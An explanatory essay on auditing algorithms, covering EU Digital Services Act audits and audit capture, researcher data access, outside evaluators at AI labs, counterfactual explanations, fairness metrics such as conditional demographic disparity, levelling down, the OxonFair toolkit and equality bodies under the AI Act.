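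Campaigners had complained that when users turned off profiling on Facebook and Instagram, it did not stay off. EY did not mention the problem. Holznagel traces this omission to a lack of clear standards. EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA bans adverts based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta took this to depend on the age the user had stated, and EY accepted that definition.

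In Mökander's terms, these audits mostly examine how companies manage their systems and involve little testing of outputs. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add simulated users, much like the sock puppets of 2014, because the systems change constantly and the platforms' own explanations can be wrong. In research they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos seen by accounts that had never commented on anything. Auditors with records of individual users could also calculate measures such as the CAPI, which outsiders rarely have the data for.

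The Commission has also examined TikTok's recommendations itself. In November 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk that its For You feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for instance about sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the finding concerns Articles 34 and 35. Two years earlier, KPMG had withheld its opinion on the main duties in both articles.

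### The case against hired auditors, and the case for them

Terzis and colleagues predicted several of these problems before the first reports appeared. They noted that the delegated regulation explicitly allows the same firm to audit both a platform's finances and its DSA compliance, and doubted that a Big Four firm would readily criticize the recommender system of such a valuable client. The platform also proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. If the auditor thinks a benchmark needs work, it can still give a "positive with comments" conclusion. Article 37(5) lets auditors leave out anything they could not audit, as long as they explain why. Terzis and colleagues expected auditors to use this provision to avoid the hardest social questions.

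AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two non-profits that investigate platforms without the platforms' consent, raised similar concerns in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* while the Commission was drafting the delegated regulation. They warn of audit capture and of "audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes a platform look accountable. They want independent auditors to have funding that does not depend on platforms, and approved researchers to see unredacted audit reports. They stand to benefit from such funding, though this does not make their argument wrong.

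The best argument for hired auditors is that they can see things outsiders cannot. Laux drew his warning from credit ratings, but they also provide some support for this argument. HKUST Business Review describes research comparing S&P, which is paid by the companies it rates, with EJR, a smaller agency paid by investors. S&P had the worse conflict of interest, yet it detected corporate fraud earlier and more accurately because companies gave it private information. S&P's detection also improved after 2008, when American law made it easier to punish agencies for misleading ratings, while EJR's did not.

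DSA auditors also have the private information, but so far they have mostly used it to check procedures. Fear of liability made S&P more careful, but it appears to have led DSA auditors to withhold opinions. If the Commission wants the benefits that the S&P research describes, it will probably have to make withholding an opinion without justification as risky for an auditor as giving a wrong one.

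The reports have still made some useful facts public. For example, Facebook's threshold for "frequently" posting illegal content is seven infringements in a year, and the penalty at that point is a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, and regulators can now challenge it.

### Research without a contract

Article 40 of the DSA also lets researchers at research organizations apply to a national regulator for data they need to study a systemic risk. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform, which must supply the data or offer an effective alternative. The platform neither chooses nor pays the researchers, which removes two of the main causes of capture. Article 40(12) separately gives researchers access to data that is already public on the platform.

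The Commission adopted detailed rules on researchers' access to non-public data in July 2025, and they took effect that October, so there has been little time for results. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Hired auditors have been less help, since EY and KPMG gave no conclusion for Facebook and TikTok on Article 40(12), which covers that access.

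The DSA also makes platforms report each moderation decision in the EU, such as removing a post or making it less visible, to a public database. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When transparency falls short*, analysed 1.58 billion of these reports from the eight largest social media platforms between March and October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament election in June. Several platforms had described special measures for the election in their risk reports, but Tessa and colleagues found no significant change in reported moderation around it. Either the measures made little difference or the format of the database hid them. Outsiders can't tell which, but an auditor with access to internal records could.

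Mittelstadt has also taken part in research that needed neither a contract nor a legal order. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell examined public records on Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites where people share AI models. They found almost 35,000 versions of image generators that had been adapted to depict a particular real person. Most were on Civitai, and together they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. 96% targeted women, and many were apparently meant for making sexual images without consent. Adapting a generator could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes. Neither website is on the Commission's list of very large online platforms, so the study also illustrates the first fault in the DSA, harm on platforms below the threshold. As with any study of public records, there were limits to what the researchers could learn,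 and they could not tell from download counts who used a model or how many images they made with it.

Mittelstadt's 2016 claim that platforms must cooperate or be compelled for audits to happen now looks too pessimistic about impact audits. He and his co-authors counted deepfake models without anyone's permission, and Gauthier and colleagues measured the political slant of X's feed with a browser extension. The claim still seems right for functionality audits, because outsiders cannot examine how a platform's ranking works without access. But compulsion has been less effective than he hoped. The law required platforms to hire auditors and give them access to their systems, but several auditors declined to give an opinion on the algorithms.

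### Outside evaluators at AI laboratories

Similar questions now arise at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that as these companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth. Anthropic (October 2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that it had given six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four evaluators, including METR, that publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Neither company describes its arrangement in terms of audit capture, but each chose its evaluators and controls their access, two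 of the conditions that worried Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt in 2021.

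## Trustworthiness audits of AI systems with Wachter and Russell, from 2021

An auditor with full access still needs tests that work and a standard for judging the results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Trustworthiness Auditing for AI* project ran from September 2021 to December 2024. The institute planned to gather evidence on whether existing accountability tools work, and to combine technical methods, standards and guidelines in a "meta-toolkit". It planned to validate the toolkit through case studies in healthcare and open science. The Sloan Foundation, one of the funders, made its grant to Mittelstadt and wanted a toolkit "for use in diverse contexts".

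Two works that credit this funding deliver part of the plan. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested two popular fairness toolkits and found that both could make groups more equal by harming one group. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), including the same three researchers, released OxonFair, free software that can avoid this. It is narrower than the promised meta-toolkit because it covers fairness but not explanations. Its developers tested it on stored datasets, a few of them medical, which is a weaker test than use in a clinic.

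### Explaining a decision without opening the algorithm

The project built on earlier work about explanations. In 2016 Mittelstadt had expected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to require explanations of automated decisions. A year later he, Wachter and the philosopher Luciano Floridi published an article arguing that the regulation gives people no right to them. They distinguished a general account of how a system works from an account of why it reached a particular decision. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the three took to mean the general account. Only a recital, an introductory passage without binding force, mentions an explanation of the decision itself.

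In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that companies could give counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision. For example, suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to twice her years in her job, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has five years in her job scores 40. The lender could tell her that she would have received the loan with an income of £40,000. She could use this information to improve her chances, or to object that the lender recorded her income wrongly, without knowing the formula.

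To find such an explanation, a computer looks for inputs x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the system and y′ is the result she wanted. The first term penalizes inputs that don't produce that result, and the second penalizes inputs far from her real data. The computer raises the weight λ until the result is close enough to y′. Whoever defines the distance d influences which explanation the applicant hears, because ten years in the job would also have got her the loan.

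A mobile phone company refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The ruling contradicts the 2017 article's narrower reading of the law but fits the 2018 proposal well. The Court said that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be. Companies that claim a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

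Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU law that sets requirements for AI systems based on their risk, adds a right to explanation. Mittelstadt (2024) points out in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* that the Act does not specify what counts as an explanation.

The loan applicant couldn't tell, even from a good explanation, whether the lender rejects women more often than men. To find that out, someone has to compare many decisions.

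### Comparing the accepted with the rejected

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European law doesn't provide the fixed rules a company would need to automate this comparison. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence to admit. The researchers consider this flexibility an advantage, but worry that without a common starting point, companies could choose whichever fairness metric, or formula for comparing groups, suits them best.

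They therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence. This measure compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted, within sets of comparable cases. For example, an invented university has two departments. Department A has 80 male and 20 female applicants and accepts half of the total. Department B has 20 male and 80 female applicants and accepts a tenth of the total.

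| | Accepted | Rejected | Women among the accepted | Women among the rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department A | 40 men, 10 women | 40 men, 10 women | 20% | 20% |
| Department B | 2 men, 8 women | 18 men, 72 women | 80% | 80% |
| Whole university | 42 men, 18 women | 58 men, 82 women | 30% | 59% |

Across the university, women's share of rejected applicants is 29 percentage points higher than their share of accepted applicants, but within each department the difference is zero. The overall gap arises because most women applied to the department that rejects nine in ten applicants. Delaney and colleagues describe the same pattern in a famous case at Berkeley, where the overall admissions figures showed a strong gender bias but the individual schools showed little.

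The second set of figures isn't automatically the right one. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, give the example of a company that hires only people taller than 180 cm. An auditor who compared only applicants above that height might find no disparity between men and women. But a woman would challenge the height rule itself as indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A court would ask whether the rule has a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate.

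Comparing within departments is fair if the university has good reasons for offering so few places in department B, but it hides the problem if the university has underfunded the subjects that women tend to choose. An auditor can calculate both sets of figures, but choosing between them is a legal judgement.

This freedom also leaves the metric open to abuse. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, describes "fairness hacking", in which developers choose the metric that makes their algorithm look fair. Meding's criticism applies to fairness metrics in general. Wachter and colleagues hoped that a standard metric would prevent the practice, but a company required to use conditional demographic disparity can still choose the condition. Delaney and colleagues add that dividing people by several attributes produces many small groups, some of which will show a disparity by chance.

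Averaging can also hide disparities. If women did 20 points worse than men in one department and 20 points better in another of the same size, the average disparity would be zero, although both departments might need to justify their results. Auditors should therefore report each department's figure as well as any summary.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues trained systems under a constraint meant to equalize acceptance rates, then calculated the metric on three standard datasets. The constraint performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and its justification. This supports using the metric as evidence for a judge, the only use Wachter and colleagues claimed for it.

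### Equality that helps nobody

Mittelstadt and colleagues warned in 2023 that measures such as conditional demographic parity, which calls for equal acceptance rates among comparable cases, are useful for detecting disparities but risky as targets. Developers can meet them by levelling down, or worsening results for the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. For example, if a screening system detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, developers could make the rates equal by reducing the first to 70%. The system would then miss 20 more of every 100 patients with cancer in the first group without detecting any more in the second.

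Their example is a system that underestimates Black patients' risk of lung cancer. Its developers could start by changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". The system would then catch more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary scans, which is worthwhile because a missed cancer does far more harm than a scan. Eventually, though, further changes would produce too many false alarms. If a gap between Black and white patients remained, the developers could close it only by missing more cancers among white patients.

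This can happen without any developer intending it. Requiring equality sets no standard for how good the results must be, so a system that detected no cancers would meet the requirement. Developers usually look for the most accurate system that is roughly equal across groups. They lose the least accuracy by changing the least certain predictions, upwards in one group and downwards in the other. Improving results only for the worse-off group means changing predictions that are more certain, which reduces accuracy more.

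To see how common the problem is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code for two toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, making small changes to Fairlearn's. In both cases the gap between men and women shrank partly because the better-off group's results got worse. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered the detection rate for every group. Standard reports don't show this because they give only the difference between groups. An auditor who relied on them would prefer a system that detects 70% of cancers in both groups to one that detects 90% in one and 75% in the other, though the second is better for everyone.

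Levelling down has a history outside computing. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can serve a good purpose. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Developers might similarly withhold a system's best performance to force a company to fix it for everyone. But someone has to choose and defend such a tactic, whereas most levelling down by software is accidental.

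Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument is strongest for goods like accurate diagnosis, where helping one patient need not make another worse off. It is weaker for jobs or university places. If an employer has ten jobs and gives more of them to women, fewer men will get one. They acknowledge that removing an unjustified advantage may require some levelling down when resources are scarce.

### A minimum for every group

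Their alternative is a "minimum rate constraint". A health service might require the system to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group, instead of requiring equal detection rates. For the same degree of equality, this usually reduces accuracy more than the standard methods do. The health service would also need money for the extra scans. Mittelstadt and colleagues think people should debate the right minimum for each use rather than choose whatever is mathematically convenient.

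OxonFair puts the idea into practice by adjusting thresholds. Many AI systems give each case a score and make a positive decision if the score is high enough. OxonFair tries different thresholds for each group and discards any combination if another is both more accurate and fairer. It then picks the most accurate remaining combination that meets the user's requirement. If the system has no data on which group a person belongs to, a second program predicts it.

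The toolkit searches for thresholds on data that the system did not see in training, because a system can memorize its training data and appear perfectly fair on it. In one test on income data, Fairlearn reduced the gap in detection rates between groups to zero on the training data, but the gap was 8.8 percentage points on new data. OxonFair's gap on new data was 1.1 points, with the same accuracy of 81%.

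Delaney and colleagues also tested minimum rates on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using the task of recognizing 26 attributes such as blond hair. The table shows each method's average accuracy when it had to detect a minimum share of positive cases among both men and women.

| Minimum detection rate | No fairness method | Best rival method | OxonFair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 89.0% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
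| 75% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 79.8% | 81.8% |

OxonFair was the most accurate at every level, and its lead over the other methods grew as the requirement became stricter. Raising the minimum from 50% to 90% reduced OxonFair's accuracy by about eight points.

Results on text were less consistent. In a test of hate speech detection on Twitter, one setting cut the gap in detection rates between men and women from 21.4 points to 2.1, but accuracy fell from 89.8% to 84.7%. Delaney and colleagues found that the toolkit did substantially worse on text than on photographs, and suspect that the text datasets contained too few positive examples. On American data about reoffending, they tried to bring a conditional measure of disparity between racial groups below 0.025, but on new data it fell only from 0.15 to 0.07.

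A minimum rate does not by itself prevent levelling down. If the minimum is 70%, a system that detects 90% of cancers in one group could fall to 70% and still comply. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the change raises overall accuracy, so they added a setting that allows the share of positive decisions to go up but not down. Anyone using the toolkit to protect patients should probably turn it on.

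Levelling up is harder when capacity is limited. A hospital might be able to offer follow-up appointments to only 40% of patients, and use OxonFair to get the best possible detection rate in the worst-off group. Delaney and colleagues show that the solution is then to equalize the rates, because extra appointments for one group have to come from another. Levelling up without taking anything from anyone therefore requires spare capacity.

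Delaney and colleagues describe setting different thresholds for different groups as a form of positive discrimination, and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. A man who is denied an interview with a score that would have been enough for a woman could complain of direct discrimination, which Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues say is difficult to justify under EU law. The case for separate thresholds seems much stronger in cancer screening, where a lower threshold for one group need not deprive anyone else of care.

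### Documents and tests for equality bodies

Mittelstadt's 2024 handbook explains how equality bodies, the national organizations that help people challenge discrimination, can investigate high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education and credit. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, released the handbook in 2025.

Under the AI Act, the companies that provide these systems mostly assess their own compliance. Mittelstadt calls this weaker oversight than assessment by an outside body. Audit capture is a worry about outside auditors who depend on the company, but here there is often no outside auditor. The provider also defines the system's intended purpose and expected accuracy. It could set a low expected accuracy for a group that the system serves badly, and the system would appear to work as intended.

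Article 77 lets equality bodies request any documents that the Act requires a company to keep, if they need them for their work. These should include bias test results and a description of any steps taken to correct bias. If the documents are not enough to show whether a system has violated fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, to organize technical testing. Under Article 79, that authority can order the company to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. Only bodies that their government has named for this purpose have the Article 77 rights.

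These rights could help with a problem that Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised in 2021, the job advert that never reaches one group. The high-risk category covers software that places targeted job adverts, and an equality body would not have to wait for a complaint from people who never knew what they had missed. It would still face the six obstacles that Mittelstadt lists:

- Courts have described unlawful disparities in phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", which are difficult to turn into numbers.
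- Judges have often relied on intuition, and may not admit statistical evidence.
- People may not realize that an algorithm has put them at a disadvantage.
- AI can disadvantage groups that the law does not protect, such as users of a particular web browser.
- Companies often lack data on ethnicity, religion and other protected characteristics, without which nobody can compare the groups.
- Most fairness research draws on American law, which doesn't translate directly into European law.

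Technical standards will determine much of what the documents contain, but Mittelstadt does not expect them to define when a disparity becomes unlawful. He advises equality bodies to assess this themselves, ask for several fairness metrics and check for levelling down. Meding also finds the Act's rules on discrimination inconsistent and recommends more specific methods for auditing and testing.

Mittelstadt also tells equality bodies to examine how a company has defined its groups. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply for jobs, and a system accepts 30, 50, 50 and 30 of them. The acceptance rate is 40% for Black applicants, white applicants, women and men. A company that compared acceptance rates by race and by sex separately would report no disparity, even though Black women were much less likely to be accepted than Black men or white women.

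In 2024 Mittelstadt could only describe a hypothetical investigation, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. Most of them were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The delay affects equality bodies because they can request only the documents that the Act already requires companies to keep.
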